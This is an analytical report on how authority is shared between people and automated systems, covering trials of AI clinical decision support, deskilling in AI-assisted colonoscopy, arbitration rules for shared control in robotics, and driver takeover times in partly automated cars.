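The early evidence on language models and diagnosis came from written cases. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and compared them with physicians who worked without it. Sánchez reports that physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a written case supplies facts that a doctor in a clinic has to collect. Sánchez calls the study the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. That can be true only if we count just trials with physicians, because AI Consult has since been tested in a randomised trial with clinical officers and real patients.

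Before that trial, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians from January to April 2025. The comparison covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, which began in March, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits. Their figures imply that the raters saw treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. If the ratings are sound, this is a real improvement on a very high error rate.

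There are reasons to be cautious about these results. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The raters also saw only the record, so a clinician's rating could improve without any change in care if an alert prompted her to write down an examination she would have done anyway. Among patients reached by phone eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could again be due to chance. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

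Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied patients as well as records in their randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. An expert panel judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

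After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, although the raw rate was slightly higher. The two results can differ because the researchers randomised clinicians, which left the patients at each clinic unevenly split between the groups. One clinic contributed 24 patients to the control group and 329 to the AI group, and another contributed 585 and 90. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw comparison is misleading. Even the adjusted result could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the effect of AI was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

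The records improved again, with the odds that reviewers found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate about 1.7 times as high in the AI group. But the tool made no detectable difference to how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever, diagnosed high blood pressure or identified malnutrition. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* takes its title from the better ratings, but the trial's main measure was patients' recovery, which the tool has not been shown to improve.

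A short trial can also miss benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with the catch. She says that on another day the child would have gone home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Without the referral, the child might well have seemed fine 14 days later, and the trial would not have counted a failure. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

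The control clinicians may also have been unusually good. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier comparison ended, so some of the control clinicians had probably used AI Consult before. During that comparison, the share of visits in which the AI group's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues took this as a sign that clinicians were learning from the alerts. If they were, and they retained what they learned, the trial would have understated how much the tool can help a clinic that has never had it.

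### Do clinicians lose the skill?

The fall in red alerts suggests that clinicians can learn from the advice. But clinicians who rely on a machine may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, particularly adenomas, which can become cancerous. Detection software draws a box around a suspected polyp on the live video. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which 54.8% of examinations with the software found at least one adenoma, compared with 40.4% without it.

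In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, before and after their clinics introduced AI software. They counted only examinations in which the software was off. The adenoma detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, so the doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients.

The study was observational, so the researchers could not separate the software's effect from that of other changes. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer polyps. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may only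 have changed their habits. Another commentator, Allan Tucker, says the department underwent major changes midway through the study.

A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

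| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain with the software was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than at the start.

This is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the software had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it in their other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. If so, the risk is greatest in a clinic that has the software in only some rooms, or when the system goes down for a day.

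The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real decline. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the group had gained well over a year of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss. The average also hides variation among the 13 endoscopists, of whom six got worse between the first phase and the last, five improved and two stayed the same. Settling the question would take a randomised trial with repeated unaided sessions, and a hospital could run a small one by switching the software off on random days.

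### How final authority becomes nominal

In all of these workflows the clinician has final authority. She can recall a woman whose images scored 1, dismiss a red alert or ignore a box on the video. Whether she uses that authority depends on how much time she has, how much she trusts the machine, when its advice arrives, and what happens to her if she overrules it and is wrong.

A radiologist in a screening programme reads hundreds of images a week, and most show no sign of cancer. When AI sorts the images by risk, cancers are even rarer in the larger, low-risk group. MASAI detected cancer in 6.4 per 1,000 women, and in Norway the older version gave a score below 10 to about 13% of screen-detected cancers. If both figures applied and nine in ten women were in the low-scoring group, a radiologist would find roughly one cancer there for every 1,100 women. She could agree with the AI all month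 and be right nearly every time, which would give her good reason to trust it but make it hard to stay alert. The obvious remedy is a second reader, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries can hardly sustain double reading because they lack radiologists.

Automation bias adds to the effect of time pressure. Sánchez reviews experiments in which readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, faulty advice from a language model misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. Sánchez grades this evidence as only a signal because it comes from single studies or simulated tasks. It still suggests that a warning and a training course are not enough to prevent automation bias.

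Reassurance from an AI can also mislead clinicians. In Penda's first study, the physicians who rated the records found a treatment error in 68% of the visits where the final treatment alert was red and 34% of those that ended with a green tick. Errors were half as common with a green tick, but a clinician who took it to mean "correct" would still have been wrong about a third of the time by the raters' standards.

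It also matters when doctors see the AI's advice. A radiologist who reads the images first can compare her own opinion with the AI's. The independent-reader workflow protects her opinion by hiding the AI's result, but it saves no reading time because two people still read everything. Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own hypotheses before they consult the system. That seems wise, although Sánchez offers it as a framework and cites no trial of it.

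Advice can also come too late. Penda tried running the check only when the clinician sent the patient on to the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back in front of the patient, so Penda moved the checks earlier. Some clinicians had been completing the record after the patient left, so Penda coached them to type during the visit, when they could still act on the advice.

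Fear of blame pushes clinicians towards agreeing with the AI. Tucker suggests that agreeing may feel less risky to an expert than overruling the AI and then having to defend a mistake. The record adds to this fear, because if a clinician dismisses a red alert and the patient is harmed, the file contains both the warning and the dismissal, whereas a clinician who follows bad advice can point to that advice. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* pooled four surveys and found that 38% of respondents worried about accountability for a misdiagnosis, but the confidence interval ran from 9% to 73%, so the estimate is very imprecise.

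Employers can also pressure clinicians to follow AI advice. After the first month, Penda saw that clinicians were leaving most red alerts unresolved, and it began tracking how many of each clinician's visits were "left in red". It sent clinicians their own rates, showed how they ranked against colleagues and offered coaching. The share of visits left in red fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. The campaign appears to have worked, but it also counted disagreement with the software against the clinician, and the rate does not distinguish careless dismissals from good ones.

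How much that matters depends on how good the alerts are. In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. The clinicians, who this time had no extra incentive to comply, followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's choice unjustified in 716. (They were judging from the record. A clinician may have known that the patient could not afford the test.)

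The Kenyan clinicians had real authority. They usually took up at least part of the advice but seldom followed all of it, even though most of it was good. Nominal authority is a greater danger in screening, where the cases are repetitive and the software is nearly always right. A hospital could check for this by counting how often its clinicians overrule the software and how often they are correct when they do. If nobody ever overrules it, either the software has become very good or the human check has stopped working, and the hospital can find out which only by having a sample of cases read independently.

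### Beyond advice

Medicine also uses collaborative autonomy. Automated insulin delivery for diabetes divides dosing decisions among the doctor, the patient and a program. The doctor sets the starting values. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and the program raises, lowers or pauses the background dose from a pump, including overnight. With most systems, the patient still enters the carbohydrates in each meal and can order an extra dose.

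The patient and the program act on the same blood sugar, so the system needs a rule for combining their doses. Typically the pump delivers the extra dose the patient orders, and the program accounts for it when setting the background dose. If she orders more insulin than the program would have given, the program may give less for the next few hours. She has final authority because she can switch the automation off, but she can't take back insulin that is already in her body. Unlike the radiologist, she also can't review each decision before it takes effect, because the program makes hundreds of them a day.

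Other systems let software make the decision instead of the doctor. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot with the company Doctronic in which software renews certain prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, doctors influence renewals mainly through the rules on which drugs qualify and which answers lead to a patient being referred to a human. Renewals are a sensible place to start because a doctor has already chosen the drug. But a renewal visit is partly for finding out what has changed, and a patient with a new symptom may not connect it with the tablets or mention it to a program.

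When software takes a patient's history for later sign-off, the doctor reads a summary of a conversation she did not hold. Her approval makes this approach appear more cautious, but if the program never asked about chest pain, nothing in the summary shows the omission. Her position resembles that of the platoon leader whose scheduler held back a message. She can correct what she sees, but she would need the transcript and time to read it to find what is missing.

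American law regulates decision-support software partly according to whether a clinician can check its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with the kind of medical information clinicians normally use, must support a professional's decision, and must let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation. Software that reads mammograms fails the condition on images, so it needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A program that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption either, but a tool like AI Consult might, depending on how well it explains its recommendations.

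In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of these conditions. It had expected exempt software to offer a list of options, but now said it would not enforce the device rules against otherwise eligible software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A single recommendation is quicker to read than a list and easier for a hurried clinician to accept without examining it. The independent review condition still applies, but a product can meet it by displaying its reasons, even if no one reads them. In the Kenyan trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes both with and without the AI.

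## How does collaborative autonomy share control?

Robotics researchers have worked on arbitration rules like the insulin pump's for more than 40 years, at first mostly for remotely operated robots. The choice of rule affects both who has final authority and how well the human and machine perform together.

### From giving orders to asking questions

*Shared Control/Autonomy*, a 2026 review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the field back to supervisory control, which William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan proposed in the 1960s. A person on Earth who steers a robot on the Moon waits seconds to see the result of each movement, so it works better to send the robot a goal and let it handle the movements. In the early 1970s, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory began using the term "shared control" for a closer arrangement, in which a computer monitored the operator's inputs,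 inferred the task and acted accordingly. The term "shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later, with a German experiment on a space robot. Researchers have often used the two terms interchangeably.

In these systems, the person gave commands and the robot carried them out or improved them. *Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 1999) describes a robot that acted as a peer and also made requests of the person. The system treated the person as a limited and imprecise source of information.

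In *Robot as Partner*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur give the example of a robot driving forward when its range sensors disagree about whether something is in the way. If it can't ask for help, it can wait (perhaps indefinitely), make a possibly unnecessary detour, or drive on and risk damage. With collaborative control, it sends the operator a camera image and asks for help. The operator might see that the obstacle is only tall grass and tell the robot to continue.

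Each question had a priority, an expiry time and a required level of expertise, which the system used to choose what to ask when several requests were waiting for the same operator. The system also used adaptive interaction, keeping a user model so that it could suit its questions to a novice or an expert and give less weight to answers from someone who was often wrong.

If the operator did not answer, the robot's level of autonomy could rise. This rule has a large effect on authority because silence can count as permission, whether the operator is content to let the robot continue or has left the room.

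In mixed-initiative systems, which are closely related, either side can start an exchange, offer to take over a task or ask the other to do so. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) explains that some of these systems also shift authority according to the demands of the task, delays in communication or the operator's workload. In much of the later work on shared autonomy, the robot infers what the person wants instead of asking. It tracks how the person moves a joystick, estimates which object they are reaching for, and helps them reach it. This spares the person from answering questions, but a wrong guess directly affects the robot's movement, whereas a question lets the person correct the robot before it acts.

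### What each side needs from the other

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) argues that designers can't create teamwork just by dividing a job into tasks and assigning each to a person or a machine, because what one partner should do often depends on what the other is doing. Its example is a blind person with a guide dog. The person needs the dog to find a safe path, but relying on the dog creates a new need to control where it goes.

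Johnson and colleagues name three requirements for such a partnership:

- **Observability** means that each partner can perceive what the other is doing and what state it is in. The person feels through the harness that the dog has stopped.
- **Predictability** means that each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. The dog stops at every kerb, so the person knows what a stop there means.
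- **Directability** means that each can influence what the other does. The person tells the dog to turn left, and the dog can block a step into traffic.

A robot that displays its plan and follows it exactly meets two of these requirements, observability and predictability, but it is still a bad partner if the operator can't change the plan after seeing a mistake in it.

Some dependencies are necessary, while others are only useful. A robot that can fetch a drink from the refrigerator by itself doesn't need help, but it will finish sooner if someone tells it the drinks are on the table. Dividing the job into tasks tends to miss this kind of help, because the robot already has everything the task requires.

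Johnson and colleagues illustrate their method with their own entry in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams competed on three tasks. A competition can show that a whole system works, but not how much each requirement contributed, because the teams differed in many ways. The list of requirements is therefore more useful for checking a design than for predicting its performance.

### Four schemes

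Most systems that share control use one of four schemes or a combination of them.

| Scheme | What the person does | What the machine does | Who has authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Sets goals and monitors | Carries out each task | The person over goals, and over actions by stepping in |
| Blending | Gives commands continuously | Gives commands continuously | Both at once, in shares that the rule sets |
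| Switching | Controls alone for some periods | Controls alone for others | Whoever has control, subject to the rule on transfers |
| Guardian | Gives the commands | Intervenes only in danger | The person, until the machine detects danger |

The boundaries between these forms of control are not strict. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching as a special case of blending, in which one side or the other always has a 100% share. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) uses the term "safeguard operation" for the guardian approach, in which the robot steps in to stop a command that would cause a collision. It describes such overrides as intrusive and recommends blending the commands smoothly instead.

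A guardian intervenes least often, but when it does, the machine has final authority. The morphine pump with a lockout is a simple guardian, and some aircraft restrain their pilots in a similar way. The person's freedom depends on how broadly the designer defines danger. If a mobile robot will not pass within a metre of any object, its operator has little control in a crowded room.

### When two safe commands make a dangerous one

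Blending usually takes a weighted average:

u = a·h + (1 − a)·m

Here h is the human's command, m is the machine's command, a is the human's share of control, from 0 to 1, and u is the command that the robot or vehicle follows. If a driver and the system have equal shares, and the driver steers 4 degrees left and the system steers 2 degrees left, the car steers 3 degrees left.

The split of control can change from moment to moment. In the approach that *Flip Co-op* calls "predict-then-blend", the machine estimates the person's goal and takes a larger share of control as its confidence rises. When someone begins to move a robot arm towards a crowded table, the person's share, a, might be 0.9, because the target could be any of several objects. Once the hand is clearly approaching a cup, a might fall to 0.3, giving the machine most of the control over lining up the grip.

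The average can fail even when both commands are good. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead, and the driver steers 10 degrees left to avoid it while the system steers 10 degrees right. Counting right as positive, equal shares give

u = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0

and the car drives straight into the obstacle. Nor are equal shares the only problem. If it takes at least 8 degrees in either direction to clear the obstacle, the car hits it whenever the driver's share is between 10% and 90%. The safe steering angles lie on both sides of a gap, and an average of one from each side can fall into the gap.

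One remedy is for the machine to account for the person's choice before it plans. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that in linear blending the machine plans independently of the operator. Even a perfect model of the driver would not help, because the machine would use it only after choosing to go right. If the machine accounted for the driver's left turn while planning, it could look for the best way round on the left.

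Another approach is to reduce the machine's share of control when it and the person disagree. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule for a robot arm, based on the distance between the person's intended position and the machine's. Applied to the car, the rule could give the driver nearly full control, and the car would pass on the left. But the two may disagree because the person is about to make a mistake. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* gives the example of a wheelchair user whose commands lead towards a vacuum cleaner. The machine's commands differ greatly from the user's, so a rule based on disagreement would reduce its help just when the user needs it. Giving the machine more control also has a drawback, since people like to keep control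 and may not accept a movement very different from the one they asked for.

Guler and colleagues also check the command after blending, which adds a guardian to the blend. Their software measures how far the robot is from the nearest obstacle and subtracts a safety margin to get the remaining clearance. It then limits how much of that clearance the robot can use up in one step. In simplified form, the condition is

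change in clearance ≥ −γ × clearance

where γ sets how fast the robot may approach. With γ at 0.2, a robot that is 10 cm outside the margin may move 2 cm closer in the next step, and one that is 1 cm outside it may move 0.2 cm closer. Within these limits, the software chooses a movement that follows the blended command as well as it can. Engineers call such a limit a control barrier function. A more common method adds a penalty for being near an obstacle, but then the software can accept a near miss if it makes the robot follow the command more closely.

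In simulations and a virtual-reality study with ten people, the robot spent less time violating its safety margin and performed the task about as well as before. Participants reported more trust and less interference, and preferred shared control with the filter. These results are encouraging for a small study, but the software only approximates the solution, so it cannot strictly guarantee safety. The filter also does not resolve the disagreement over whether to go left or right. If the blended command points straight at an obstacle, the safest small correction may be to stop in front of it.

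### Switching as a comparison of costs

Switching avoids the problem of averages because only one side is in control at any moment, but deciding when to transfer control is difficult. Hagenow and colleagues describe systems that transfer it at fixed stages of a task. This makes the person's work easy to plan, but if suturing is one of those stages, the surgeon must take over every time, even if the robot rarely needs help. Other systems transfer control to the person when the robot's confidence falls or it strays from its intended path.

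A more general rule compares costs. Control should change hands when

expected cost of the present controller > expected cost of the other + cost of the transfer

Suppose a drone's autopilot has an expected penalty of 10 in gusty wind, counting both flight errors and effort, and a pilot has an expected penalty of 7. If transferring control adds 2, the pilot should take over, since the total of 9 is less than 10. If it adds 4, the total is 11 and the autopilot should continue. The transfer penalty also keeps control from switching back and forth whenever one side has a slight advantage.

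The comparison assumes that the other controller is available. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) allows for a person who may not respond. In its model, the machine can take control from the person only if both agree. When the machine has control, the two can agree to give control to the person, or the person can try to override the machine without its agreement, which succeeds with probability p.

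Banik and Hovakimyan define p differently in their two 2026 papers. In *Principled Authority Switching*, it is the chance that the person will override. In *Flip-Team*, it is the chance that an attempt succeeds, given interface delays and other design limits. The remedies differ because a tired pilot lowers the first probability, while a faulty switch lowers the second.

Let G be the extra future cost of leaving the machine in control rather than the person. A takeover costs the person c_h in effort and attention, and an agreed transfer also costs the machine c_m. Measured against a future in which the person already has control, the three options cost:

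- G, if the machine continues
- (1 − p)G + c_h, if the person tries to override
- c_h + c_m, if both agree to a transfer

Trying to override is cheaper than leaving the machine in control when G > c_h/p. It is cheaper than an agreed transfer when G < c_m/(1 − p). Both conditions can hold only if p is at least

p* = c_h / (c_h + c_m)

For example, with c_h at 0.3 and c_m at 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. If p is 0.7, an override is the best choice when G is between about 0.43 and 0.67. If p is 0.3, G would have to be both above 1.0 and below 0.29, so an override is never the best choice. Below the threshold, Banik and Hovakimyan advise designers to alert the person or make taking over easier instead of relying on an override.

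The published rule seems to have a flaw below the threshold, where it leaves the machine in control until G reaches c_h/p. By the three costs above, an agreed transfer already has a lower cost once G exceeds c_h + c_m. With p at 0.3, the rule delays the transfer until G is 1.0, although an agreed transfer would have a lower cost from 0.5. The proof in *Flip-Team* never compares these two options. As a result, a person who is unlikely to intervene would get control later than the model's own costs justify.

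### What the quadrotor test found

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, that had to descend to a set altitude. The simulated human corrected errors faster than the machine but used more control effort. The researchers set p at 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the middle of the descent and 0.4 near the end. The table shows the averages over 1,000 runs.

| Strategy | Total cost | Switches | Time under human control |
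|---|---|---|---|
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Human takes over when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

The Flip-Team rule cost 6% less than leaving the human in control and 11% less than leaving the machine in control. The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35% and 47%, but its table contradicts those figures.

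Switching control based on the size of the error did worse than not switching at all. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary transfers, but that strategy switched only half as often as theirs, so the timing of the switches must also have mattered. They also report that when the machine had control, the human's best policy was to keep trying to override it from early in the descent, but p was then 0.3, too low for an override to be worthwhile under their own formula.

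In *Flip-Team*'s simulation of a vehicle keeping to its lane, the rule's worst-case cost was about 19% lower than the machine's but only about 1% lower than the human's. In a simpler simulation, the threshold was 0.636, but overriding did not become worthwhile until p reached about 0.68. An override can be the best choice only if p passes the threshold and the cost gap falls within the right range.

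The tests say little about whether a real person would be ready. No people took part, and the simulated human flew at full skill from the first moment of control. The whole descent lasted three seconds. With almost two switches per run, the human had control for about 1.7 seconds in total, which is hardly long enough for a real pilot to understand the situation. The model can represent the slow start of someone who is out of the loop only as a higher transfer cost, which somebody would have to measure. (Researchers have measured how long drivers take to resume control of a car.)

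Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating p by counting how often the person overrides the machine when it has control and has not asked for a transfer. The count includes moments when there was no reason to intervene, so an attentive operator supervising a good machine could get the same low score as one who was asleep. A high score is also ambiguous, because a nervous operator may override often and fly badly. They acknowledge that p does not directly model trust, workload or the importance of the task, and that the model needs testing with real operators. Until then, the model is mainly useful for showing that a switching rule should allow for the drawbacks of a transfer and the chance that nobody responds.

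### Which methods are common now?

Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers that three leading robotics journals and conferences published from 2020 to 2024. The most common method was optimisation, used in 41 papers, in which software searches for the movement that best meets several aims, such as staying close to the person's command and avoiding obstacles. Blending was used in 32 papers, supervisory control in 14 and switching in 12. Fourteen papers used virtual fixtures, which are software boundaries that guide a tool as a ruler guides a pencil. Some papers used several methods.

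Most of this work aims to improve what the person does. In 111 of the papers, the main benefit was improving the person's input, for instance by damping the tremor in a surgeon's hand. The review covers only general robotics publications, so it may underrepresent fields such as surgery that have their own conferences.

Few of these papers used generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling their training data. Only three used a large language model, all in 2024. Hagenow and colleagues therefore reviewed newer work separately and found several uses for generative models in shared control, including simplifying the controls. A robot arm has many joints, but a joystick moves along only two axes, so a model trained on demonstrations learns which arm movement the user probably intends by each push of the stick in the current situation.

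Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into plausible actions, can also correct the person's command. A robot can treat a clumsy command as a noisy version of a good one and clean it up. These models can also represent several distinct ways of doing a task, which could help with the obstacle. The driver could steer to choose between left and right, whereas a weighted average merges them. In one such system, the person sketches a path or nudges the robot arm, and the software favours generated movements that match this input.

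With language models, researchers have also returned to the robot that asks questions. In one system, the language model receives examples of situations that call for human help and then decides when to request it. But the robot still has to recognise that it is in difficulty, so it will not ask for help when it is confidently wrong. Hagenow and colleagues report that generative robot policies remain brittle and that researchers are still working out how to measure the policies' uncertainty.

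### Does sharing control keep people engaged?

Designers hope that sharing control will prevent people from falling out of the loop, because someone who keeps acting also has to keep watching. Fong and colleagues found some support for this in a study where people helped a robot explore a cluttered space. Novices said the robot's questions helped them understand its problems. Experts grew tired of answering but said the dialogue kept them involved. These findings show how people felt, but the researchers did not report testing whether operators noticed faults sooner or took over more successfully.

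The argument also applies better to some of the four schemes than to others. Supervision and switching leave people with long periods in which they either just watch or do something else. Of the 195 papers in Hagenow and colleagues' review, there were 31 in which the main aim was to save the person's time, often so that they could work on another task until the robot needed them. A person who does that may get more done, but will know less about what the robot has been doing.

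Blending requires continuous input, which Banik and Hovakimyan regard as a heavy burden on the operator. But an operator can provide that input without understanding the situation, and blending can hide their mistakes. If a driver's share of control is 0.3, a steering error of 10 degrees changes the car's steering by only 3 degrees. This makes the drive safer, but the driver gets little sign of the error and may discover it only when the system stops helping. A guardian keeps the driver busier because it leaves the whole task to them, although they may come to rely on it to catch mistakes.

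Some designers measure the operator's engagement and adjust the system to it. Hagenow and colleagues describe a robot that estimates its operator's attention and allows closer passes to obstacles when attention is high. This seems wiser than assuming that a busy operator is attentive, but it depends on the same kind of uncertain measurement as augmented cognition.

The usual experiments are small, and too short to settle the matter. In the review, 41 of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants, and the median for the rest was ten. Most experiments lasted less than an hour, but boredom, misplaced trust and loss of skill may take much longer to develop. Over months, people may also adapt their goals to what the machine can do. Hagenow and colleagues imagine a household robot that makes good coffee and terrible tea, whose owner gradually settles for coffee. The owner could be fully engaged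 every morning and still choose coffee because of the robot's limits.

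## Who is in charge of a partly automated car?

The car industry has the best-known scale of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels in its standard J3016, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive anywhere a person could). The levels divide three duties between the driver and the car: steering and controlling the speed, watching the road, and responding when the system fails or reaches its limits.

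| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers and controls the speed? | The system | The system | The system |
| Who watches the road? | The driver | The system | The system |
| Who responds when the system can't cope? | The driver, with or without a warning | The driver, after a takeover request | The system, which brings the car to a safe stop |
| Example | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Mercedes's Drive Pilot | A driverless taxi |

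At Levels 3 and 4, the system drives only within set conditions, such as certain motorways in good weather or the streets of one city. A Level 3 driver may look away from the road but must be ready to respond to a takeover request, and so cannot sleep. A Level 4 car doesn't need a driver within its set conditions.

The level describes the driver's duties, not how capable the software is. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can follow a route through a city, but it is Level 2 because the driver has to watch throughout. Drive Pilot is Level 3, though it works in far fewer places. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, Drive Pilot was the only system above Level 2 available to American consumers in 2026, on certain roads in California and Nevada.

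A driver can also pass through several levels in one trip. *Toward AI Standardization* (Huang, Lo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who uses Level 3 on the highway and then drives manually in dense city traffic. The paper criticizes the SAE levels for defining who is in control but not how the person and the system should work together while control passes between them.

### Seven seconds, 210 metres

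Suppose a driver is reading email in a Level 3 car at 30 metres a second (108 km/h). The system detects a closed lane ahead and issues a takeover request with seven seconds' notice. If the car doesn't slow down, it covers 30 × 7 = 210 metres in that time.

Huang and colleagues divide the driver's response into perceiving the signal, working out what is happening, and carrying out a manoeuvre. The timings below are illustrative.

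| Time since the request | What the driver does | Distance to the closure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Hears a chime | 210 m |
| 1 second | Looks up from the phone | 180 m |
| 2 seconds | Puts hands on the wheel | 150 m |
| 3 seconds | Sees that the lane is closed and checks the mirror | 120 m |
| 4 seconds | Starts to brake | 90 m |

Whether 90 metres is enough depends on the road. If v is the speed, b the rate of braking and T the length of the warning, the latest moment at which the driver can start braking and still stop in time is

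t = T − v / (2b)

On a dry road, with b at 8 metres per second squared, the limit is 5.1 seconds after the request, and a driver who starts braking at 4 seconds stops with about 34 metres to spare. On a wet road, with b at 4, the limit is 3.25 seconds, and the same driver hits the barrier at about 48 km/h. Steering into the next lane takes less distance than stopping, but the driver has to know that the lane is empty.

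In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of takeover time, usually the time from the request to the driver's first action. The average was about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were faster in urgent situations and after an earlier takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet, or when their other task was visual. A driver who brakes after 2.7 seconds has 129 metres left, barely enough to stop on the wet road.

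An average is a poor basis for designing a warning, though, because the drivers who are slow to take over are the ones who crash. In those studies, the average times for individual conditions ranged from under one second to nearly 20. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control with no emergency and no deadline, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Many would surely have taken over faster if a lane had been closed ahead, but a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers more than 770 metres in 25.7 seconds.

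Laboratory drivers are also better prepared than most. *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes an experiment with older adults with and without cognitive impairment, a group that researchers often leave out. They sat in a real car mounted in a Toronto simulator. Before the test they had a ten-minute practice drive with Level 3 automation, and anyone with severe simulator sickness dropped out. These precautions were sensible, but a car's owner might get their first real takeover request on a dark road after months of driving without one.

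### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Takeover time measures how quickly the driver first acts, not how good the action is. A driver can get a hand to the wheel within a second or so but needs longer to work out where the other cars are and how fast they are approaching. To judge quality, researchers also measure how hard the driver brakes, how much the car swerves, how close it comes to other cars and whether the driver checked the mirrors.

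Drivers can take over quickly but badly. In a 2013 simulator study by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds' warning made faster but generally worse decisions than those given seven. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after resuming control before their steering settled. At 30 metres a second, the car would have travelled more than a kilometre by then. A system that records "driver has taken over" after three seconds may be handing the car to someone who is still out of the loop.

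Under international rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, the car begins an emergency stop if the driver does not respond to a request to take over, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The system therefore has to make the request early, which it can do for a motorway exit that is on its map. If a load falls off a lorry, the system has no advance warning and has to brake or swerve by itself.

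Level 2 has no such allowance, because the driver is supposed to be watching already and the definition guarantees no warning at all.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

The best independent evidence gives little support to either the hope that having less to do makes drivers fresher and safer or the fear that it makes them bored and less attentive. This evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI).

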